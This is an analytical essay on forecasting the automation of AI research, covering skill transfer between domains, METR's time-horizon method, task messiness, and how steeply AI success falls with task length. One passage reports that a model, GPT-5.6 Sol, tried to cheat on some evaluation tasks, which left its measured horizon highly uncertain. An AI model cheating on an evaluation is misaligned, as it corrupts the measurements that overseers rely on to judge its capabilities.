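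The researchers took tasks the model had solved only after training and compared its work on them before and after. The trained model checked every requirement and tested its work more thoroughly. They conclude that it had learned a way of finishing work, since it already had most of the knowledge. A habit like that might also help an AI run experiments. But all six benchmarks test computer work, much of it coding, and the researchers looked only at newly solved tasks, which favours examples where the training helped.

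The same group had earlier trained a model on office work with no software tasks, and the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software problems, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. This result is better evidence that skills carry over between fields. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in showing that its data is widely useful.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict how a computer system will respond to an action. When its developers trained it only on command-line responses, its score rose by 14.2 points on the command line, 11.5 on software projects, 11.8 on web search and 5.0 on calls to outside tools. These gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which again suggests that the training brought out knowledge the model already had.

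Together, the experiments don't exactly fit either of Burnham's worlds. Skills that the original training text covered well improve with almost any practice, while other skills mostly need their own practice. One result fits the contingent world, in which a developer has to teach one model many skills separately. Yang and colleagues found that training on mathematics after science cut the science score from 38% to 25%, but training on a mix of mathematics, science and logic problems produced a model that roughly matched or beat the single-domain models in each domain.

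### What this means for timing

If one general ability drives AI capability (the "deep" world), every research task improves whether or not anyone trains for it. If scores rise together because of shared investment (the "contingent" world), tasks can still become automatable together, as long as developers pay to improve all of them at similar rates. A task that gets no training data would still improve in the deep world but could lag behind the others in the contingent one.

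If horizons start at one hour and double every four months, as in the earlier cases, funded tasks reach one work-month (167 hours) after about 30 months. An unfunded task improves only through training on the others, at some fraction of the normal speed. The table uses the fractions from the experiment with four domains, taking 12% for both logic and puzzles:

| Speed of the unfunded task | Automated if nobody ever funds it | Automated if funding starts at month 30 |
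|---|---|---|
| 100% (deep world) | month 30 | month 30 |
| 82% (like mathematics) | month 36 | month 35 |
| 50% (like science) | month 59 | month 44 |
| 12% (like logic and puzzles) | month 246 | month 56 |

These fractions come from small models and short problems, so the dates only illustrate the size of the effect. At 82%, the unfunded task arrives six months late, which hardly changes the forecast. At 12%, it arrives about 18 years late if developers ignore it and about two years late if they start paying for it once everything else is done. Paying for it earlier would shorten the delay further.

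Burnham doubts that anything in principle prevents training AI on everything, but developers have to pay for each improvement. He expects all capabilities to keep rising only while growth and investment continue. If money became scarce, a company would probably keep training the skills its customers pay for and cut back on the rest, and AI would then improve at different research tasks at different rates. Research judgement could lag even with funding, because developers often have to wait a long time for the results they would train it on.

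## Task length as the single variable

If some simpler quantity predicts which tasks AI can do, a forecaster doesn't need to know whether a general ability or shared investment raises AI scores. METR uses the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. If task length determines whether AI succeeds at research, a forecaster can extend the trend in time horizons to estimate when AI will be able to do each research task. This requires length to predict success well, across many kinds of work, and on tasks much longer than those METR has tested.

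### How METR builds a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take between one minute and 30 hours. One of these, which takes people 56 minutes, is to write a program that converts data between formats by working out the rules from examples. The remaining seven tasks are eight-hour machine learning problems from RE-Bench, such as repairing a damaged language model.

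METR paid software engineers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to attempt the longer tasks on the same computer setup as the AIs. These participants had about five years' experience on average and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR's own staff did the shortest tasks. People made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that lacked a successful timed attempt.

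METR counts only successful attempts when it estimates a task's length. On the two longer collections, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and the success rate on the longest tasks was often below half. People who gave up might have needed much longer, so METR probably underestimates the lengths of long tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied the horizon formula to the people's own results, they got about an hour and a half, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. They think this figure is artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early.

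Each AI attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt. If a task gives a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark at human level. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR then fits each AI's horizon and slope to its record of passes and failures. Tasks from large families get less weight, so ten versions of one crossword task don't count as much as ten unrelated tasks.

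| AI | Steps of 1 to 30 seconds | HCAST | RE-Bench | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | assumed 0% | assumed 0% | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 97% | 30% | 2% | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 99% | 46% | 11% | 29 minutes |
| o1 | 100% | 54% | 7% | 39 minutes |
| o3 | – | 65% | 40% | 110 minutes |

The AIs rank in mostly the same order in every column, as we would expect if one variable determined success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat o1 on RE-Bench despite having a shorter horizon, but with seven tasks and about eight runs of each, the difference is roughly six successful runs versus four.

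### How much length explains

The AIs' average success rate falls steadily as tasks get longer, and the logarithm of the time a task takes humans accounts for about 83% of the variation in that average between tasks. Kwa and colleagues also found that the AIs tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73 between the task-by-task success rates of each pair of AIs. This correlation measures whether tasks that are hard for one AI are hard for another, whereas the correlations between benchmarks in factor studies measure whether an AI that is good at one test is good at another.

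Much of the agreement between AIs comes from task length, because almost any two recent AIs will pass the three-second tasks and fail most of the eight-hour ones. To remove this effect, Kwa and colleagues took each AI's success rate on a task, subtracted the rate that the AI's fitted curve predicts for that length, and divided the difference by that predicted rate. The average correlation between AIs fell from 0.71 for raw success rates to 0.38 for these residuals.

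The remaining 0.38 counts against length as the single variable, since something other than length makes certain tasks hard for all the AIs. But it is compatible with a single difficulty scale, which doesn't need to match human time. It is also well below 1, which could be due to luck across eight runs, to skills that some AIs have and others lack, or to both. This figure alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

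Kwa and colleagues give examples of difficulty that task length doesn't capture. Two of the hardest tasks for their length ask the AI to guess a hidden function with a limited budget for testing guesses. In a separate experiment, METR took a task that asks for a fact from a folder of research papers and replaced the file names with meaningless ones. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. In the new version, it had to search more widely.

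These differences affect the level of a horizon more than its trend. If METR happened to choose easy one-hour tasks, every AI's horizon would be too long by a similar factor, and the doubling time would hardly change. So Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any one AI's horizon. The differences affect the automation window more than the trend, because the window depends on how particular research tasks differ in difficulty.

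### Messier tasks

Messiness explains some of the variation in success that task length doesn't. Two contractors and a researcher checked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 properties that make real work harder, such as a limited resource, mistakes that can't be undone, or no way to check an answer before submitting it. The average task had 3.2 of these properties. Each additional one lowered success by roughly 8% relative to the prediction from task length, and on HCAST, messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained.

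Success on short tasks rose by about 40 percentage points in just over two years for both the messier and the cleaner group, but AI could still take much longer to succeed at messier tasks. If the 8% drop in success for each extra messy property means percentage points, each property delays AI by about six months at that pace. Writing a good research paper rates about nine points messier than the average task, so AI would reach it more than four years after a tidy task of the same length. The four-year figure is only an illustration, because it extends a straight line well past the messiest task METR rated.

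The evidence on messiness has other weaknesses. Kwa and colleagues picked properties they expected to trouble the AIs of the time, which may exaggerate the effect of messiness on later ones. Few short tasks were messy, so the effects of messiness and length are hard to separate. And if Naam's analysis of real work inside OpenAI is right, the delay on messy work is growing, though the messier tasks in METR's own collection showed no such growth.

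### Difficulty learned from the results

METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used AI results on METR's newer suite of 228 tasks to estimate each task's difficulty:

log-odds of success = ability − β × difficulty

difficulty = f(log of human time) + family effect + the task's own difference

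The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Each AI has one ability, all 26 AIs share the slope β, and f can be any smooth curve that never falls. The family effect lets similar tasks be harder or easier as a group, and the last term lets two tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If f is a straight line and the other two terms are zero, this is METR's formula with the same slope for every AI.

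Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group with a model fitted to the other four. Their model was more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era AIs, whose horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fall in the nearly flat stretch of the curve, between 2 and 30 minutes.

Yet the abilities in Nguyen and Fithian's model, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). This is possible because METR converts ability into time along a straight line, which changes the units but keeps the relative spacing between AIs. Nguyen and Fithian convert ability along their curve, so their horizons differ from METR's, mainly where the curve is flat. They suggest that METR's chart may plot ability on an axis labelled in hours.

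This supports using one scale to compare AIs, because the spacing between them holds when task length is treated differently. It doesn't show that one ability is enough, because both methods give each AI only one. Nguyen and Fithian assume that it is, and list this as one of the conditions for a meaningful horizon. They also had to allow for correlation between an AI's repeated runs on the same task, because ability and difficulty didn't fully predict which AI would solve which task. A second ability would produce this pattern, but so would quirks of individual tasks.

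The window formula assumes that every doubling of task length is an equal step, and the curve undermines this assumption too. Suppose ability keeps rising fast enough to double the horizon every four months wherever the curve has its usual slope. If that slope holds beyond 40 hours, tasks from 40 to 167 hours become automatable over 8.2 months. The window is 16.5 months if the curve is twice as steep there, and 4.1 months if it is half as steep. If the curve is nearly flat there, as it is between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that differ only in length would become automatable at almost the same time. Nobody has timed enough tasks of that length to know how steep the curve is.

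### Predicting human time from AI results

*BRIDGE* also estimates difficulty from AI results, but across several benchmarks. Besides difficulty, its model gives each task a discrimination parameter, which sets how sharply success rises with ability. The data cover about half of the AI-task pairs. On METR's tasks, estimated difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human completion time (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much time.

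The researchers used this line to predict human times for other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, their predictions rose with the time categories that human annotators assigned. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, 92% of their predictions fell within a factor of two of the time the first human solver needed. Two leading AI models that guessed the times from the task descriptions did worse on both benchmarks.

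This is good evidence that one difficulty scale, learned from AI results, carries some information about human effort in software and security. But it is only partly independent of METR, because *BRIDGE* uses METR's tasks to convert difficulty into hours. *BRIDGE* also fits a straight line, so a flat stretch like the one Nguyen and Fithian found would appear only as scatter. On Cybench, the researchers left out every task that no AI had solved, because the results give no reliable difficulty for them, but a forecaster can't leave out unsolved research tasks.

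Task length was also a weaker predictor of success for some kinds of work. Success fell less sharply with estimated human time on MLE-bench (machine learning competitions) and GDPval (professional work in 44 occupations) than on METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified. Machine learning competitions are closer to AI research than most software repairs are.

The high R² partly reflects the enormous range of lengths, since METR's tasks run from one second to 30 hours, or about 17 doublings. Suppose each task's difficulty, measured in doublings, is the logarithm of its human time plus an unrelated error. If the logarithms have a standard deviation of five doublings, an R² of 0.81 implies a typical error of about 2.4 doublings. If the length of task AI can do doubles every four months, AI could easily become able to do a task ten months earlier or later than its length predicts. Among tasks spread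 evenly between 40 and 167 hours, length would then explain only about 6% of the variation in difficulty. Some of the error would come from mistakes in the human times. Still, length could predict success very well across METR's whole suite and be a poor guide to the order in which AI becomes able to do research projects.

### Other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Science questions, mathematics contests and coding all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or almost two years at four months each, which matches METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind.

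Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months. If it had started with the same horizon as an AI whose horizon on software tasks doubled every four months, its horizon would have been 28 times shorter after two years. So METR found both constant and growing delays, even among the tasks for which horizons make sense.

Time horizons didn't make sense for video understanding. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend, METR calculated that its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, or more than 16 hours. But a person might need far less time than that to answer a question about such a long video, since the answer may depend on only a few facts and the person can skip to the relevant scenes. METR also ran GPT-4o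 mini, a small model, on 3,000 questions annotated with how much of each video was relevant. Its success rate had little or no relation even to the length of the relevant segments.

METR suspects that length matters when a longer task contains more steps that can each go wrong. Price was also a poor guide to AI success on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, where o1 did no worse on higher-paying jobs than on lower-paying ones. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that the time a task takes humans predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

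The human times in METR's comparison are rough. For the contest mathematics, a researcher guessed how long test-takers should spend on each question, and for another set of mathematics problems he timed himself. METR also warns that benchmarks may get more attention in fields that are about to see progress, so slower fields could be missed. It had few benchmarks on which AI's time horizon is short, so it couldn't tell whether AI usually catches up in those fields or stalls. This matters for AI research because METR expects the date of full automation to depend on the last skills AI acquires.

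METR expects AI time horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If horizons double every four months, a hundredfold difference means a delay of 27 months, and a thousandfold difference means 40. If horizons varied that much across the activities within AI research, the first and last activities would be automated years apart, even if AI's horizon grew equally fast on all of them.

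### Where the measurements stand

Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time between 2019 and 2025 at 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. Using only tasks longer than a minute and AIs from 2023 onwards, they got 172 days, a difference that could be due to chance. In January 2026, METR updated its suite and calculated 196 days for the period since 2019, keeping its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it didn't retest. METR reports a much shorter doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but that estimate comes from fewer AIs and a shorter period.

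The recent trend in METR's results depends on the few tasks near the frontier. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique published in December 2025, points out that the leading AIs' horizons grew from one hour to four during that year, but that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in this range. If a developer trained an AI heavily on similar work, passing a few more of these tasks could lengthen the AI's horizon considerably.

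By early 2026, METR was also running out of sufficiently hard tasks. The journalist Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks that an AI can do and some that it can't, so that its horizon lies between them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the leading model two months earlier, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

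The measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was even less certain, because the model tried to cheat on some tasks. METR calculated its 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

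The highest figure is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or about 18 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the resulting interval runs from under two working days to almost six working years. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It based its view of the model partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, so this measurement isn't an independent check on whether the trend is continuing.

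On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tests publicly available models on skills relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the AIs remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. The earlier limit of 16 hours therefore applies to the old suite, and human times for the longer new tasks are harder to check.

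### From hours of work to months of research

Reliably estimating a horizon of a given length requires many tasks of about that length, some of which the AI passes and some of which it fails. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are ten 16-hour tasks. If an AI passes eight of them, a typical slope for METR's success curves implies a horizon of about 80 hours. If it passes nine, the horizon is about 206 hours. If it passes all ten, the tasks set no upper limit on its horizon. One extra pass can thus raise the estimated horizon from two weeks of work to more than a month, although the AI has never attempted a task longer than two working days.

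Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them takes many hours. METR typically collects about four human attempts per task. Four attempts at a month-long task take 668 hours, so 20 such tasks would take over 13,000 hours, more than five times the total for the original study. That assumes everyone finishes, but people failed about half of their attempts at much shorter tasks. In METR's January 2026 suite, 29% of the tasks already relied on an expert's estimate of the time because METR had no valid human time for them.

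Errors in such estimates matter most if they grow with task length, because they then distort the measured doubling time. Suppose tasks estimated at 16 hours really took 16 hours, but tasks estimated at 167 hours took only half that. A horizon that appeared to grow from 16 to 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings, would really have grown by only 2.4 doublings, and an apparent doubling time of four months would really be 5.7 months.

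Long research projects differ from METR's tasks in more than length. Each METR task is an isolated piece of work that needs much less background than a typical task in the middle of a larger project. A researcher who spends six months on a project must also decide which pieces of work to do, and change the plan when an experiment fails. Kwa and colleagues point out that success on long, realistic tasks is often too complex for a program to judge, so people would have to grade the results. A suite of shorter tasks can show that AI can do many parts of a project once someone else has divided it up.

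The trend could also speed up. Kwa and colleagues note that an AI able to do every task that human experts can, at a given success rate, would have an infinite horizon at that rate. A horizon that doubles at a constant speed never becomes infinite, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before such an AI could exist. In that case, the longest research projects would become automatable sooner after the shorter ones than the window formula implies. Measurements up to 16 hours can't distinguish this from a slowdown, because both can fit the same short tasks equally well.

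## How sharply success falls as tasks get longer

A time horizon is one point on the curve of an AI's success rate against task length. If the curve is steep, a small rise in ability turns many tasks near the horizon from failures into successes at about the same time. If it is flat, the same rise makes success slightly more likely on every task. METR's tests give steep curves, but a much larger study of paid work in general gives an almost flat one.

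### Steep and flat curves

Log-odds make slopes easy to compare. A 50% chance of success is 0 on this scale, 80% is 1.39 and 99% is 4.6. The slope is how many log-odds an AI loses when a task gets ten times longer. The table compares an AI with a slope of 2, which is typical of METR's results, to one with a slope of 0.27. Both start with a 50% horizon of ten hours, and then both improve by 1 log-odds on every task.

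| Task length | Steep curve (2) | Flat curve (0.27) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 98% → 99% | 63% → 82% |
| 1 hour | 88% → 95% | 57% → 78% |
| 10 hours | 50% → 73% | 50% → 73% |
| 100 hours | 12% → 27% | 43% → 67% |
| 1,000 hours | 2% → 5% | 37% → 61% |

On the steep curve, success on ten-hour tasks rises by 23 percentage points, while success on the shortest and longest tasks hardly changes. On the flat curve, success rises by 19 to 25 points at every length.

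Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, call the steep pattern a crashing wave and the flat one a rising tide. Workers whose tasks are slightly too long for AI to do reliably get little warning of a wave but can see a tide coming for years.

### Ratings from experienced workers

The study started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. The researchers had GPT-4 pick out the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, which left 11,768 of the 18,786 tasks. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to complete it.

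The researchers gave the examples to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and asked for answers of no more than 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five models' answers to the same example, without being told that AI had written them. These raters also estimated how long the task would take a person. The researchers counted a rating of at least 7 out of 9 as success, meaning that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

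The final dataset had 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks, after about 43% of the initial data was discarded for quality reasons and replacements were collected. Half the ratings were for examples that take a person 2.75 hours or less, and a tenth were for examples that take 25 hours or more.

The models succeeded 60% of the time. For every tenfold increase in task length, the log-odds of success fell by 0.27, which takes a 60% success rate down to about 53%. A drop of 2 would take it down to 17%. Stricter standards lowered success rates but did not make them fall more steeply with task length. Models matched an average worker 50% of the time and beat one 27% of the time.

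Success fell with task length at nearly the same rate for newer models as for older ones (slopes of 0.28 and 0.27), so newer models had improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Success fell more steeply for larger models than for smaller ones (0.32 and 0.23), and the larger models' advantage shrank as tasks got longer. Performance on long tasks could therefore lag if developers relied only on making models bigger.

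The slope also varied by type of work. It was 0.29 for computer and mathematical jobs and 0.24 for the sciences, the two groups closest to AI research. In about half of the job groups, the researchers couldn't detect any relation between length and success.

Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the leading models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from 60% to just over 70%. The failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If this continues, AI will have a success rate of 88–97% on most tasks in the study by 2030, depending on their length. The projected rate for answers better than an average worker's is 78–91%. The researchers regard these figures as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

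### Similar doubling times, different curves

METR's slope can be calculated from the gap between its 80% and 50% horizons. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter, and 80% success is 1.39 log-odds above 50%. A fourfold difference in length is 0.60 of a tenfold step on a log scale, so the slope is 1.39 / 0.60 = 2.3 log-odds per tenfold increase. A sixfold difference is 0.78 of a step, which gives 1.8. METR's own average of 0.6 per doubling equals 2.0 per tenfold increase. If the slope were 0.27, the 80% horizon would be more than 100,000 times shorter than the 50% horizon.

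Mertens and colleagues reanalysed METR's data and got a slope of only 1.08. If they fitted one curve to all the AIs together, as they did in their own main analysis, that could explain the difference. The AIs in METR's data have horizons ranging from seconds to hours, so a single curve through all of them is flatter than each AI's own curve.

Either way, METR's curves are at least four times as steep. When METR tried its method on other benchmarks, it excluded any on which most AIs had a slope below 0.25 per doubling of task length, because length then predicts success too weakly for a time horizon to mean much. The workers' ratings give a slope of about 0.08 per doubling.

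This makes the study's doubling time misleading. The length of task that the leading models completed at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's 89 days (about 2.9 months). But when the curve is nearly flat, a tiny improvement in success greatly increases that length. Mertens and colleagues point this out and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. By that measure, progress in their study was slower. The leading models gained 0.41 log-odds a year, while an AI with METR's slope and a four-month doubling time would gain about 1.8.

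The next table applies both patterns to research tasks. The flat column uses the slope for leading models, which is 0.31.

| | METR's pattern | Workers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between a 1-hour and a 167-hour task that need the same reliability | 30 months | 20 months |
| Gap between two tasks of equal length, one needing 50% success and the other 80% | 9 months | 3.4 years |
| The same, with 50% and 99% | 2.6 years | 11 years |
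| Time for success at one length to rise from 10% to 90% | 2.4 years | 11 years |

If research tasks follow the flat pattern, when a task can be automated depends less on its length than on the reliability it needs. A laboratory could hand a month-long literature review to AI less than two years after an hour-long one, but it might wait a decade longer before trusting AI with work that nobody checks. The flat pattern can therefore mean a shorter automation window if all tasks need the same reliability, and a much longer one if they don't.

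The 11-year figures are extrapolated far beyond the data. In the study's model, the leading AIs' success rate in mid-2024 was between 44% and 67% for nearly the whole range of task lengths. Raters also disagree with each other, so even a perfect AI might never score 99%.

### Is the flat curve real?

One objection is that raters have to guess what a manager would accept, whereas code either runs or fails. Mertens and colleagues think that noise in the ratings wouldn't bias the slope much, but random mistakes do flatten a pass-or-fail curve. If a quarter of all verdicts were coin flips, a true slope of 2 would look like about 1.3. However, it would take more than four fifths to bring it down to 0.27. Raters who passed every attention check also gave almost the same slope as those who failed one.

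Systematic mistakes could distort the results more. A rater who reads an answer without doing the task may miss more errors when the task is long. This would make AI look better at long tasks than it is, and the researchers' checks wouldn't catch it.

Errors in the estimated task lengths also flatten the curve. If some "20-hour" tasks really take two hours, the AI will succeed at more of the supposedly long tasks. Mertens and colleagues simulated this and found that the estimates would have to be off by a typical factor of 5.5 to reduce METR's slope from 1.08 to 0.27. They consider errors that large implausible.

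But their simulation adds error to the reported times as if those times were exact. If the reported times already contain error, the true lengths are closer together than the reported ones, and a smaller error is enough. Assuming that lengths and errors follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, a typical error of about 2.4 times would be enough. Three quarters of the variation in reported lengths would then come from error. That is a lot, but the objection is much harder to dismiss than the figure of 5.5 suggests.

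Even exact times could give a flat curve if time is a poor measure of difficulty. Suppose an AI solves every task below a certain difficulty and none above it, and that difficulty is unrelated to length. Success would depend entirely on one ability, yet the curve against length would be flat. Nguyen and Fithian make the same point, that a single difficulty scale can be useful even if human time doesn't predict it. The study is therefore evidence against using length as the single variable outside software, but it provides little evidence about whether there is a single ability. Newer models improved by similar amounts in most job groups, as we would expect if there were a single ability, though broad investment would produce the same result.

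The choice of tasks may have the most effect on how sharply success falls with length. GPT-5 rejected any example that an AI couldn't complete in text, or that needed information from outside the prompt. This left out tasks that involve opening files, using software or going back and forth with colleagues. A person who needs a week for a task may spend most of it gathering information that the prompt gives the AI. The AI then has a much shorter task than the person did, so its success will depend less on the reported length.

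The researchers respond that raters found the examples realistic and that the word limit rarely mattered, since 84% of answers were under 600 words. They add that if the limit mainly hurt longer tasks, it would have made the curve steeper. But they acknowledge that their design excludes some kinds of work.

They also checked whether METR's one-second tasks explain the difference, but removing the shortest tasks only lowered METR's slope from 1.08 to 0.99. They think a more likely reason is that METR's tasks usually have one correct result, such as a fixed bug, while much paid work has many acceptable answers. They suggest that an AI fails at its first serious mistake in a chain of dependent steps. If an engineering task that is ten times longer has ten times as many such steps, and nothing else differs, a slope of 0.27 instead of 2 would mean that an office task that is ten times longer has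 only about 1.4 times as many.

AI research includes some tasks that a single mistake can ruin and others that can succeed despite one. For example, one bug can make a long training run fail, but an overview of earlier experiments is still useful if one paragraph is weak.

### Sudden changes inside a smooth curve

Each model in the study answered each example only once, so a 60% success rate could mean that a model has a 60% chance on every example, or that it always succeeds on 60% of them and always fails on the rest. Researchers need repeated runs to tell these two cases apart.

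METR runs each AI on the same task several times, and 83% of these sets of runs all succeed or all fail. Nguyen and Fithian would expect 60% if the runs were independent. Zhao uses the same data to estimate how often two runs of the same task both succeed. These estimates imply that, on tasks of the length that GPT-5 completes half the time, a success on one run means about an 87% chance of success on another run of the same task. For the ten leading AIs tested on METR's newer suite, this figure ranges from 78% to 90%. It would be 50% if tasks of equal length were equally hard.

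Zhao also cites a 2026 preprint by Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which an AI has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. This length was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It would have been about seven times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard.

So a pooled curve mostly shows how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Average success could rise gradually even if success on each task jumps abruptly, as long as the jumps come at different times. The 11 years in the table might then be the time between AI mastering the easiest and the hardest tasks of a given length.

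Runs may also agree because they all use the same prompt. An AI that always passes one version of a task may still fail on small variations, so running eight slightly different versions would test it more thoroughly than running the same prompt eight times.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, modeled each task's difficulty in METR's data as depending on its length plus a random amount specific to that task. A sizeable share of the tasks were as hard for AI as typical tasks 22 times longer. That gap is 4.5 doublings of the time horizon, or about a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time.

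An "80% horizon" can therefore mean either the task length at which an AI has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds at 80% of all tasks. The second is shorter because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance on an average task, but half the tasks are 3 log-odds easier than average and half are 3 log-odds harder. It will succeed at 99% of the easy tasks and 17% of the hard ones, or 58% overall. For a 50% horizon, the two effects cancel and the definitions agree.

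Moss calculated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty but 0.8 minutes across all tasks. METR had reported about 15 minutes. He concluded that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long because they were for tasks of average difficulty.

Thomas Kwa and Alex Barry, who work on METR's horizons, disagreed with Moss in the comments. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, so the hard tasks already lower its 80% horizon. Moss conceded that he was wrong to say that METR's method describes average tasks, but still doubted that it matches his overall figure. Barry had built a similar model, whose 80% horizons for recent AIs were about twice as long as METR's.

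Barry suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the human completion times for real differences in difficulty. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Barry recalled hearing that only about 60% of such estimates fell within a factor of three of the measured time. If so, the typical error is about a factor of 2.4, the same size as the error that could explain the flat curve in the workers' ratings.

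The dispute affects dates but has little effect on the gaps between them. If horizons keep growing exponentially, Moss's model gives these dates for reaching one month of work and 125 years of work, a requirement he associates with the AI Futures Project's automated coder:

| Definition of success | One month | 125 years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | September 2028 | July 2032 | 46 months |
| 80% on average tasks | February 2029 | December 2032 | 46 months |
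| 80% across all tasks | October 2030 | August 2034 | 46 months |

An accelerating trend fits the same data about equally well and shortens the gap to about two years under all three definitions. The gap therefore depends far more on whether progress is speeding up than on which definition of 80% success is right.

### Does the risk of failure grow during a task?

The shape of the curve could also show how AIs fail. In 2025, Ord hypothesized that an AI runs a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. He based this on the idea that a task might be a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt.

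Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, which allows the risk to change as a task goes on:

success = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here t is the task's length and λ sets the scale. If k is 1, the risk is constant, as Ord had assumed. The risk falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI. In response, Ord gave up his constant-risk hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He reports that k has stayed around 0.6 as AIs have improved, while λ has grown. A larger λ moves the whole curve to longer tasks without changing its shape.

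For people, k is about 0.37, which gives a flatter curve. If a person and an AI both had a four-hour horizon, the person would have about a 20% chance of succeeding at a 40-hour task, and the AI about 6%. The person would do worse than the AI on very short tasks.

The table compares Ord's original curve, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 and METR's curve for an AI with a four-hour horizon:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
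|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 77 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 0.1% |
| Weibull | 36 minutes | 12 seconds | 6% |
| METR's | 48 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 12% |

The constant-risk model and the Weibull curve give 99% horizons that differ by about four doublings, or 16 months at a four-month doubling time. By comparison, when METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method in 2026, recent 50% horizons changed by at most 20%, or about a third of a doubling. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but that the data don't show which is right for very short or very long tasks. Much useful work needs 99% reliability, but he therefore considers all 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

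Zhao argues that Hamilton and Ord's conclusion doesn't follow, because a curve across many different tasks can't show what happens within one task. Suppose an AI has a constant 1% chance of failing in each minute of easy tasks and a constant 10% chance in each minute of hard ones, with equal numbers of both. The overall failure rate is 5.5% in the first minute. After 30 minutes, the AI has failed at most of the hard tasks, so almost all the attempts still going are on easy ones, and the rate is about 1.5%. The overall rate falls even though the risk within each task stays the same.

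Repeated runs can also help show whether the risk of failure rises during a task. If the risk is the same in every minute, the chance that two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. This holds even if some tasks are harder than others, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. If the risk rises during a task, the chance that both one-hour runs succeed should instead equal the chance that one run succeeds on a task shorter than two hours.

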